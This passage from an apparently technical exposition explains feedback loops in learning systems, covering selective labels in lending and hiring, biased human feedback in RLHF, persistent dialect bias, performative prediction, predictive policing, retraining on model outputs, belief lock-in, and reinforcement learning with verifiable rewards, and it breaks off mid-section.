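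Such errors are also hard to detect when outcomes are recorded only for accepted people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal outcomes among accepted people don't imply equal outcomes in the whole population. If a bank accepts only the safest applicants from two groups, 90 percent of borrowers in each might repay, even though repayment rates across the full groups could differ greatly. One common fairness test compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. When applied only to accepted applicants, it always shows perfect equality, because everyone in that sample was approved.

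Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can create a false gap. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for the share of people able to repay,

apparent gap = true gap + (rejection rate × prediction error in one group) − (rejection rate × prediction error in the other)

where the prediction error is the average error for rejected people. Suppose two groups are equally able to repay, and the bank's predictions are 20 percentage points too low for rejected applicants in both. If the bank rejects 10 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, its figures will be too low by 2 points for one and 12 points for the other. The group it rejects more often will look 10 points worse, although the predictions were equally wrong for both. The bank could take this as support for its earlier decisions.

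### Hiring with and without exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied selective labels in 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, so the records show whether an interview led to a job only for the remaining 5 percent.

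The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. Both predicted the probability that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The supervised algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring algorithm used upper confidence bounds, which raised the scores of applicants whose chances were harder to predict, often because the data contained few people like them. Both updated their predictions as new results came in.

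| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of all applicants but a smaller share of those the recruiters chose to interview. The supervised algorithm cut that share by more than half, while the exploring algorithm raised it to almost twice their share of applicants. The exploring algorithm led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised one, but its estimated hiring rate was still well over twice the recruiters' rate. Even without data on race, ethnicity and gender, it chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

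To estimate the algorithms' rates, Li and colleagues had to account for applicants whom the company never interviewed. They used inverse propensity weighting, a method for testing a new policy on old records, and gave more weight to interviewed applicants of the kinds that recruiters rarely chose.

The weighting works only if interviewed and rejected applicants with the same recorded details had the same chances on average. This is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't, although they did see some extra details, such as a university's name where the researchers had only its rank. The weights also can't provide information about kinds of people the company almost never interviewed. The estimate for the exploring algorithm is probably the less certain of the two, since that algorithm deliberately favors applicants about whom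 there is little data.

Two other checks support the main finding. Among applicants the company interviewed, both algorithms' scores predicted who would get a job, while a score that imitated the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to the result. The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. The strict recruiters' candidates did no better than the lenient recruiters' candidates, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting promising people from details missing in the data. Li and colleagues used the same differences in strictness to study borderline applicants, and found that those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to get a job and to be Black or Hispanic.

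Li and colleagues compared an algorithm that explores with a supervised one that doesn't, but they didn't test a pessimistic one. The supervised algorithm didn't penalize uncertainty and had no rule keeping it close to the recruiters' choices, yet it chose even fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. A company that removed every conservative rule from its training could get the same result. A pessimistic algorithm might choose fewer still, because it would mark down the applicants to whom the exploring algorithm gave extra credit.

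### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Li and colleagues define a good applicant as one who meets the company's own hiring standards and accepts its offer. If interviewers were prejudiced against some applicants, the records of who got a job would reflect that. Interviewing more of those applicants would supply the missing outcomes, but those outcomes would reflect the same prejudice. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of hired workers. These were more positively related to the algorithms' scores than to a model of the recruiters' choices. This is some reassurance, but it comes only from people the company had already decided to hire.

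Better coverage doesn't correct errors in the records. In the running example, suppose the company measures reward with a customer survey, and action A includes a request for a good rating. The request raises A's recorded mean from 0.60 to 0.80 without helping anyone. The survey is accurate for B and C, whose means are 0.62 and 0.75. With unlimited trials of all three, a learner with no conservative rule would choose A every time and earn a true mean reward of 0.60, even though it had correctly measured C's at 0.75. A conservative learner would do the same, because its deductions would have shrunk to zero.

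Correcting such an error requires information that the records don't contain. In the university example, Rateike and colleagues assume that potential has the same distribution in every social group. Under that assumption, any difference in grades between groups must come from something else, and a learner can try to remove it. They treat the missing grades as a separate problem, which requires the university to give every applicant some chance of admission. Their method also learns from the application details of rejected students, which makes training more stable. But the grades can't confirm the assumption about potential, and if it is wrong, the correction will introduce a new error.

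*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly biased records can make a language model worse than it was before training. The experiment used questions designed to provoke common errors of human judgment, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears. Each question had one sound answer and one that reflected the error. To imitate biased human feedback, the researchers created four comparisons for each question, three of which favored the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

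The language model gave the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time before training and 1.8 percent of the time afterward. The training included a KL penalty, but at a strength of 0.04 it offered almost no protection. If three comparisons in four favor the biased answer, a reward model that fits them exactly will rate that answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 0.04 gives about 27, so the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the biased answer by about e^27.

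By the same formula, keeping the sound answer at 40 percent on a question where it began at 42.4 percent would require a penalty strength of about 11. But a penalty that strong would also block useful feedback. If three comparisons in four had correctly favored the sound answer, its probability would have risen only to about 45 percent. A KL penalty applies the same way to good and bad feedback, so it can protect the old behavior only by resisting both.

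More feedback of the same kind didn't help either. With five biased comparisons for every sound one, the model again gave the sound answer 1.8 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, it did so 47.9 percent of the time, slightly above its starting rate.

Horter and colleagues improved the result by giving less weight to suspicious comparisons. Another language model estimated the probability that each preferred answer reflected an error of judgment, and a formula converted this estimate into a weight. An estimate of 0.3 gave a weight of about 0.95, while an estimate of 0.5 gave about 0.05. Three biased comparisons at the lower weight would therefore count for much less than one sound comparison at the higher weight. Trained this way on the same 3-to-1 feedback, the model gave the sound answer 67.6 percent of the time.

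The improvement depended on whether the judging model could recognize each error. For the 21 kinds of error that it identified with over 85 percent accuracy, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the share was at most one point higher. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each kind of error, because the judge sometimes systematically preferred the wrong side. The correction therefore came from separate evidence about the answers, and not from changing how strongly the model was tied to its old behavior.

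### Old biases in language models

Several studies report that language models keep biases through later training, which could suggest that conservative updates preserve them. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied prejudice about dialect. They gave a model a social media post in either African American English or Standard American English and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts didn't mention race, so the test can reveal associations that a model doesn't express when asked about race directly.

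They started with Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, and trained it with three methods on the same set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers:

- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones, measured relative to a reference model.
- *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) generates several answers, compares each one's reward with the average of the others, and applies a KL penalty.
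- *Odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO) also compares preferred and rejected answers, but the formula that the researchers give for it has no reference model.

The table shows the average association of traits with African American English. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.35 means a trait is about 1.4 times as likely after a post in that dialect. The last column is the score for unfavorable traits minus the score for favorable ones.

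| Model | Unfavorable traits | Favorable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

All three methods left the bias in place, and the link with unfavorable traits became stronger. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained much more extensively, has scores closer to zero, but the difference between unfavorable and favorable traits is still larger than in the original model. These averages come without margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise.

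The bias also persisted under ORPO, which doesn't tie the model to a reference model, so it shouldn't be blamed on the KL penalty. The comparison is not a clean test, because ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. Training was also light. It adjusted only a small set of added parameters and hardly changed even the qualities it was supposed to improve. The average score from one reward model rose from −6.8 to −6.3 after DPO and fell slightly after the other two methods, while Llama 3 Instruct scored −4.7.

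The feedback may also have had little to do with dialect. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that training on preferences about harmless answers does not necessarily correct a hidden association. They translated about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English, but the general pattern remained, and the average association of traits with that dialect increased. The translated examples exposed the model to more of the dialect but provided no evidence against the stereotype that its speakers are lazier or less intelligent than others.

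Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when the question is worded differently. They trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, using three random seeds for each combination. They then checked whether the resulting biases depended more on the original model or on the instructions.

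The original model mattered more than the instructions. When each model's bias scores were plotted as a point, models with different origins were on average 12 percent farther apart than models with the same origin. Models with different instructions were only 4 percent farther apart than models with the same instructions. A similar pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained outside the study.

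However, a difference of 12 percent leaves a lot of variation unexplained by the original model. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the text they were first trained on may not account for the whole difference. Individual scores also changed noticeably between random seeds, although averaging over several runs made the patterns clearer.

Itzhak and colleagues used only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They used no reward and no explicit penalty, such as a KL penalty, for moving away from the original model. Their results show that biases can survive training without a conservative rule, especially if the new examples contain little that would correct them. The results don't show whether a KL penalty would have preserved the biases more strongly.

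Neither study separates the effect of a penalty from that of weak or irrelevant feedback, and the formula for a KL penalty shows why both can produce the same result. If the feedback rewards two answers equally, the optimal policy keeps their old odds exactly, however strong the penalty is. If the feedback favors the unbiased answer, a strong enough penalty still keeps the odds close to their old value. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two cases by looking only at the trained model.

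A bias may persist because the update rule penalizes departures from the old system, or because the feedback is unrelated to the bias. To find out which is the main cause, researchers would need to train the same model on feedback that directly discourages the bias, at several penalty strengths including zero, and then repeat the runs with unrelated feedback. If unrelated feedback is the main cause, targeted feedback should reduce the bias even under a moderate penalty. If the penalty is the main cause, the bias should shrink only as the penalty weakens.

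## Retraining on data the model has influenced

In the running example, the pessimistic successor takes A for every request. When the company adds the successor's records to the log and retrains, C's score (its lower confidence bound) stays at 0.348, and each new version takes A again.

### How a neglected action stays frozen

C stays frozen for as long as four conditions hold:

- The system sends every request to the action with the highest score.
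- Nobody else supplies records of C.
- Results for A reveal nothing about C.
- A or B keeps earning well. C gets a turn only if both their scores fall below 0.348, which is less than half of what C would earn.

Pessimism guarantees that the behavior locks in here, but a learner that picks the option with the highest observed mean can also stop choosing C permanently if C's first few trials go badly.

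*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of failure can happen without a very unlucky start. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, buy one and leave a review. Both products start with the same number of reviews, and reviews of one reveal nothing about the other. If the products are close in quality, the probability that nobody ever buys the better one is at least on the order of 1 ÷ √(starting reviews). Quadrupling the starting reviews only halves this minimum. The minimum applies whether customers go by the average rating or mark down uncertain products, however strongly. A small share of optimistic customers greatly reduces the loss, because everyone else can read their reviews.

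According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate typically runs some risk of permanent failure. The exceptions are problems in which a bad action's own results reveal that it is bad. For instance, if the company knew that its best action earns 0.75, A's long record at 0.60 would prove that A is not the best. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls such problems self-identifiable and shows that this kind of learner reliably succeeds only on them. They are also so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed.

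One remedy is to add random noise to the system's choices, but conservative training can limit how much noise helps. *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024) studied programs that bid for advertising space and learn repeatedly from data that earlier versions collected. Some noise in the bids improved the next version by supplying new information, but too much made it worse because conservative training kept it close to the noisy, poorly performing policy that had collected the data.

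### Stable models and best models

Researchers study this kind of loop under the name *performative prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome that it is about. If a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default, for example, the higher interest makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two properties that a model might have in such a setting:

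- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data therefore leaves it unchanged.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when we judge every model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the probability of heads is 70 percent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is about 77 percent, because the coin then comes up heads 77 percent of the time. The optimal forecast is 90 percent. It is wrong, since the coin then comes up heads only 80 percent of the time, but it makes the result more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170. "Optimal" refers only to the chosen measure of loss, and a forecaster can reduce that loss by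 steering people.

The difference can be much larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give a formula for which retraining leads to the worst possible model. We can apply it to a bus company that sets its level of service between 0 and 10. Demand settles at 0.8 times the level of service, and

profit = service × demand − service² ÷ 2

The company starts with service at 10 and demand at 8. If demand stayed at 8, cutting service to 8 would raise profit from 30 to 32. A model trained on the latest data therefore recommends the cut, but demand then falls too.

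| Times retrained | Service | Demand | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The only stable point is no service at all, which earns nothing. The company started at the best level of service but moved away from it because each cut looked like an improvement on the data it had at the time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there give no reason to doubt the model even though a better one may exist.

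The policy "always A" is also performatively stable, since retraining on its own records returns it unchanged. The bus company can at least calculate what another level of service would have earned at the current demand, but the company with the log can't calculate what C would have earned from records of A.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

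ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. In words, the model's influence on the data must be weak compared with the loss function's pull toward the best fit. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. For the bus company that factor is 0.8, so 21 retrainings remove at least 99 percent of the distance.

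This condition guarantees that retraining settles on a stable model, but not that the model is good. Perdomo and colleagues also give an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, but it can be too loose to help. For the bus company, the limit is 16 on a scale from 0 to 10.

If the model's influence is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle on one model. In one example, any forecast of at least 0.5 makes the outcome 0, and any lower forecast makes it 1. A model that learns from the last outcome alternates between forecasting 0 and forecasting 1 forever. Such abrupt effects are common in practice. A school might offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can noticeably change the student's real chances.

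*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the system choose at random among several models. In the alternating example, the system could forecast 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. The outcomes would then be evenly split, and the forecasts would have an average squared error of about 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best fixed forecast on the same outcomes. The mixture is therefore almost stable, although no single model is. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture always exists, however strongly the models affect the data. One way to find one is to run any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then choose at random among the models it produced.

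That approach can require many deployments, which is a problem for a company that can release only a few dozen models a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same researchers give a method in which halving the tolerated error adds a roughly fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total.

These results show that stability is easier to reach, but a stable mixture need not be close to optimal. A company whose model stops changing knows that more retraining of the same kind is pointless, but not whether an option it no longer tries would have done better.

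### When retraining recovers an independent signal

Retraining can also remove an old bias, even if the model strongly influences its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows this for outcomes that depend partly on something the model can't change. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is then

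α × quality + β × current prediction

where α is the strength of the independent signal and β is the strength of the feedback. The platform chooses its next prediction to minimize the average of

(prediction − watch time)² + δ × prediction²

The second term is a penalty on large predictions, with strength δ. The sum is smallest when (1 + δ) × prediction equals the average watch time, so

next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

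Repeating this step multiplies the influence of the first model by β ÷ (1 + δ) each time. If feedback is positive and β is less than 1 + δ, that influence disappears, and the prediction approaches

α × quality ÷ (1 + δ − β)

In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on an item's quality. Even without a penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove about 90 percent of the original error.

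The penalty matters when feedback is stronger. In the next table, α is 0.5 and β is 2. A good video has quality 1 and an initial prediction of 0, while a poor one has quality 0.5 and an initial prediction of 1.

| Round | Good video, δ = 3 | Poor video, δ = 3 | Good video, no penalty | Poor video, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
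| 3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 3.5 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 19.75 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.125 | none | none |

With the penalty, the good video overtakes the poor one in the fourth round and stays ahead. Without it, both predictions keep growing, and so does the original mistake. The penalized predictions end at a quarter of the true quality, so they are too small but in the right order, which Hardt calls recovering the direction of the signal. A platform that only needs a ranking can also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This recovers the direction for positive feedback of any strength, unless the predictions start out exactly opposite to the true signal.

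The ranking is reliable only if feedback is about equally strong for every item. Hardt lets the strength vary and finds that each item then has its own limit. If β were 3.5 for the poor video and 2 for the good one, their limits would be 0.5 and 0.25, and the poor video would stay ahead permanently. A platform whose display boosts one kind of content more than others could therefore keep favoring that content, however often the platform retrained.

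Hardt's result also assumes that deployment never removes a case from the data. The platform may show a video much less often, but it must still show it sometimes. The result needs this assumption because it calculates the best prediction for each video from that video's own outcomes, and a video nobody sees has no outcomes to correct its prediction. The policy "always A" violates the assumption by removing C from the new data, so Hardt's result gives no reason to expect that retraining will bring C back.

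Hardt's main results also assume that each round supplies unlimited data, so even a video that gets one view in a million has an exact average. A real platform with a million views a week would have one record of that video, and a pessimistic rule would sharply lower its estimate for the video because it has so little data.

### Pulling toward an earlier model

Hardt's penalty pulls every prediction toward zero. Many conservative rules instead pull the new system toward an earlier one, either the latest version or a fixed reference. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, extends his model to both cases. It concerns predictions, so it corresponds only loosely to constraints on a policy.

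If the penalty is δ × (prediction − current prediction)², the update becomes

next prediction = (α × quality + (β + δ) × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

At the limit, the next and current predictions are equal, so δ cancels out and the limit is α × quality ÷ (1 − β), the same as without a penalty. The penalty only slows the approach, because each round leaves (β + δ) ÷ (1 + δ) of the remaining distance instead of β.

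If the penalty is δ × (prediction − first prediction)², the update is

next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction + δ × first prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

and the limit is

(α × quality + δ × first prediction) ÷ (1 + δ − β)

As the platform keeps retraining, its predictions now approach a limit that depends on the first prediction. The table shows the result for α = β = 0.5, δ = 1, a quality of 1 and a first prediction of 0.

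| Round | No penalty | Pull toward the latest model | Pull toward the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Both penalties have the same effect in the first round, so a single update can't show which one will preserve the old prediction. The prediction also settles sooner under the penalty that pulls toward the first model, so an incomplete correction could look finished.

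With a fixed penalty for moving away from the first prediction, retraining converges to a weighted average of that prediction and the limit it would reach without the penalty. The first prediction's weight is δ ÷ (1 + δ − β), where δ is the strength of the penalty and β is the strength of the feedback. With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, the weight is two thirds. It would be one half without feedback and about 91 percent with β at 0.9. Feedback increases the weight because the first prediction affects the new data as well as the penalty.

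This can preserve a wrong ranking. With the same settings, a poor video of quality 0.5 and a first prediction of 1 ends at 0.83, while the good video that started at 0 ends at 0.33. Either retraining without a penalty or pulling toward the latest model would eventually put the good video ahead, with predictions of 1 for the good video and 0.5 for the poor one. However, when feedback is strong (β of 1 or more), pulling toward the latest model only slows the growth of the predictions and doesn't limit it.

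### Patrols and recorded crime

Police discover incidents mostly where they patrol, just as a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when a department uses those incidents to plan its next patrols.

An urn of red and black balls can represent a city with two areas. Each color stands for an area and each ball for a recorded incident. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back, so each area's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that color.

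If crime is equally common in both areas, the department never learns this. The patrol shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting counts. In Oakland, the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379 of them. If their true crime rates were equal, an urn model starting with those counts would keep sending about 62 percent of patrols to the first area, give or take a few points. As data accumulated, the department would become more confident that the first area had more crime, even though the rates were equal.

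If the rates differ, patrols eventually concentrate almost entirely on the area with the higher rate, however small the difference. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other. With equal patrols, the second area gains 11 records for every 10 in the first. It then gets more patrols, which produce still more records, and nothing in the model stops this. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which here would mean nearly equal patrols.

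Reaching that limit can take an extremely long time, though. If we average out chance, the second area's count grows as the 1.1 power of the first's. Starting from ten records each, the second area would not receive 90 percent of patrols until the first had about 35 billion records. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and early luck would matter more than the one-point difference in rates. Patrols concentrate much faster if the rates are further apart or the department discards old records.

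The researchers used estimates of drug use to set the true incident rates in their simulations. These were 3.69 incidents a day in the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents and 2.82 in the area with the second most. Each record had a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. Patrols in proportion to the true rates would send 56.7 percent of officers to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days, the simulated department moved toward sending all of them there. The researchers also compared the first area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents, but its estimated rate was only 1.6 times as high.

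Residents' own reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on where officers go. They correspond to the independent signal in Hardt's model. Discovered incidents alone provide no such signal, since an area without patrols contributes none. If the department gives both kinds of record equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues puts the first area's long-run share at about 60 percent, regardless of the starting counts. That is much closer to 56.7 percent. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

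One correction for predictive policing changes the incident records and leaves the prediction software alone. If a police department sends 90 percent of patrols to one area and the rest to another, it discards 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover in the first area and 10 percent of those in the second. With 100 patrols and a discovery rate of 10 percent in both areas, officers find nine incidents in the first area and one in the second. The department keeps an average of 0.9 incidents from each, so the records correctly show equal rates. Inverse propensity weighting has the same effect, because it gives a record less weight when patrols were more likely to be sent to its area.

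In the urn simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the true proportions. The researchers also tested it on PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police and others have used, running 300 simulated years for each pair of areas. PredPol's patrol shares varied widely without the correction and didn't approach the true proportions. The correction made them fluctuate around those proportions, though still with a lot of noise.

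The correction can only reweight incidents that someone has found. If police stop patrolling an area completely, there is nothing to reweight. If officers record more incidents in one area for the same amount of crime, the correction preserves that error.

### Training on a model's own labels and text

A model can also influence its future data by producing it. People use a model to tag photographs or draft text and post the results online, where developers collect them to train the next version. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) asked when this amplifies a bias.

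Suppose a program is given photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If it always gives the most likely label, it will label every one as a nurse. If such labels make up 80 percent of the new data and accurate human labels make up the rest, 93 percent of the new examples will be labeled as nurses. A program that instead picks labels at random in the proportions it learned will label two thirds as nurses, which leaves the proportions unchanged.

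The first program is more accurate, at 67 percent compared with 56 percent for the second, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the one that amplifies the bias. The pessimistic successor similarly raised the frequency of A from 90 percent to 100 percent. But here the amplification comes from always giving the top answer, without any conservative rule.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the total bias that can build up. Let δ now stand for the largest bias that one round of training adds to whatever was in its data, and assume that this doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The model's bias then never differs from that of the human data by more than

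δ × (new human examples + new generated examples) ÷ new human examples

If 80 percent of the new examples come from the model, the limit is 5δ. At 50 percent it is 2δ. The bias therefore stays small if each round adds little of it and people keep supplying a reasonable share of the data.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In one, half of all images showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80 percent generated labels, the share of images the model labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Another used photographs of activities in which about 70 percent of the people were labeled female. After 16 rounds with 80 percent generated labels, the model predicted "female" for 97 percent. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" for 90 percent, so most of the increase came before any feedback. Bias toward "male" also grew for activities in which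 men were the majority.

For text, they trained the small language model GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared two ways of generating the completions. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the likelier words, while beam search looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the limit, which they had calculated from an estimate of δ.

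Amplification doesn't always make a model worse by every measure. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 percent with sampling and fell to 11.5 percent with beam search. The share in the original text was 23 percent, so beam search moved the model further from its source, but most people would welcome that change.

Hardt analyzes a language model that copies the proportions in its training data perfectly, so training adds no bias. If each round uses only new data, 90 percent from the current model and 10 percent from people, the model's difference from human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. If all the data comes from the model, the model never changes and keeps any initial bias.

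Keeping old data slows the correction. If developers add the same 90-to-10 mixture each round and never discard earlier data, the difference eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Halving the difference then requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand, compared with four if the new data is half human and half generated text.

These calculations again assume unlimited data in which every relevant context keeps appearing. With a finite sample, one round's generated text can omit a rare phrase by chance. If the next model learns only from that text, it may stop producing the phrase, and only human data can then restore it.

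### People and language models learning from each other

In the feedback loops above, people supply an independent signal, but that signal weakens if the model also changes what people believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched, whether or not easily obtained evidence could have prevented it.

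In one mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement and gives a language model their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The language model combines these estimates, and everyone sees the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they entered earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, enter their increased confidence into the model, and count the same evidence again in the next round.

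The outcome depends on

number of people × the model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model

where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If the product is at most 1, everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, their beliefs converge on a false value. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

The threshold exists because each round adds a constant amount of new evidence but multiplies the evidence already circulating. With 100 people and trust of 0.11 in each direction, the confidence circulating in the loop grows by about 10 percent a round. Errors in the earliest measurements grow with it, and new measurements eventually have almost no effect. At a trust of 0.09, the circulating confidence fades and new measurements outweigh it.

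The threshold looks easy to cross when there are many people, but trust may fall as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. The model also assumes that people never notice the repetition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people could both counter lock-in.

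They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, playing the public and another copy playing an authority that summarized everyone's views. The views came from Reddit debates about four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the simulated people converged on similar views near one end of the scale. But they were instructed to trust the authority to a certain degree, and they received no new evidence about the topics. The simulation therefore shows that language models with such instructions can converge without new evidence, but it doesn't test whether contrary evidence would have changed their views.

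Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with versions of ChatGPT. They analyzed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over about a year and measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each new version, because developers train new versions on more recent human data.

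The first prediction had mixed support. On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second prediction had stronger support, as the trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes that the researchers could test. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who was writing, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures of variety but statistically significant on only two.

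A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data. It may be better at certain tasks or refuse different requests, and either could change what people write about. Other events around the same dates could also have affected the trend. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A fall in variety is also a much weaker finding than lock-in, since users who write about fewer ideas may still change their minds when they see good evidence.

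They propose randomized experiments to separate these explanations. For example, researchers could give volunteers a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some of them, then compare how the two groups' beliefs change. To test for lock-in, the experiment would also have to show both groups evidence against their beliefs and measure how much each group's beliefs changed in response.

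## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their starting point

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train language models to solve math and programming problems. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. The check doesn't depend on what the model tends to write, but the model writes all the attempts, so its initial tendencies determine which correct attempts can be rewarded.

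Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can add to a model's abilities. Some think it only *sharpens* the base model (the model before this training), making it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Others think it *expands* the set of problems the model can solve. If RLVR could only sharpen, the model would never learn to solve problems the base model couldn't, however long training continued.

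Most studies of the question use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, is 92 percent. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k measures which problems it can solve at all.

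### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

In a popular training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. In its simplest form, each attempt has

advantage = its own reward − the group's average reward

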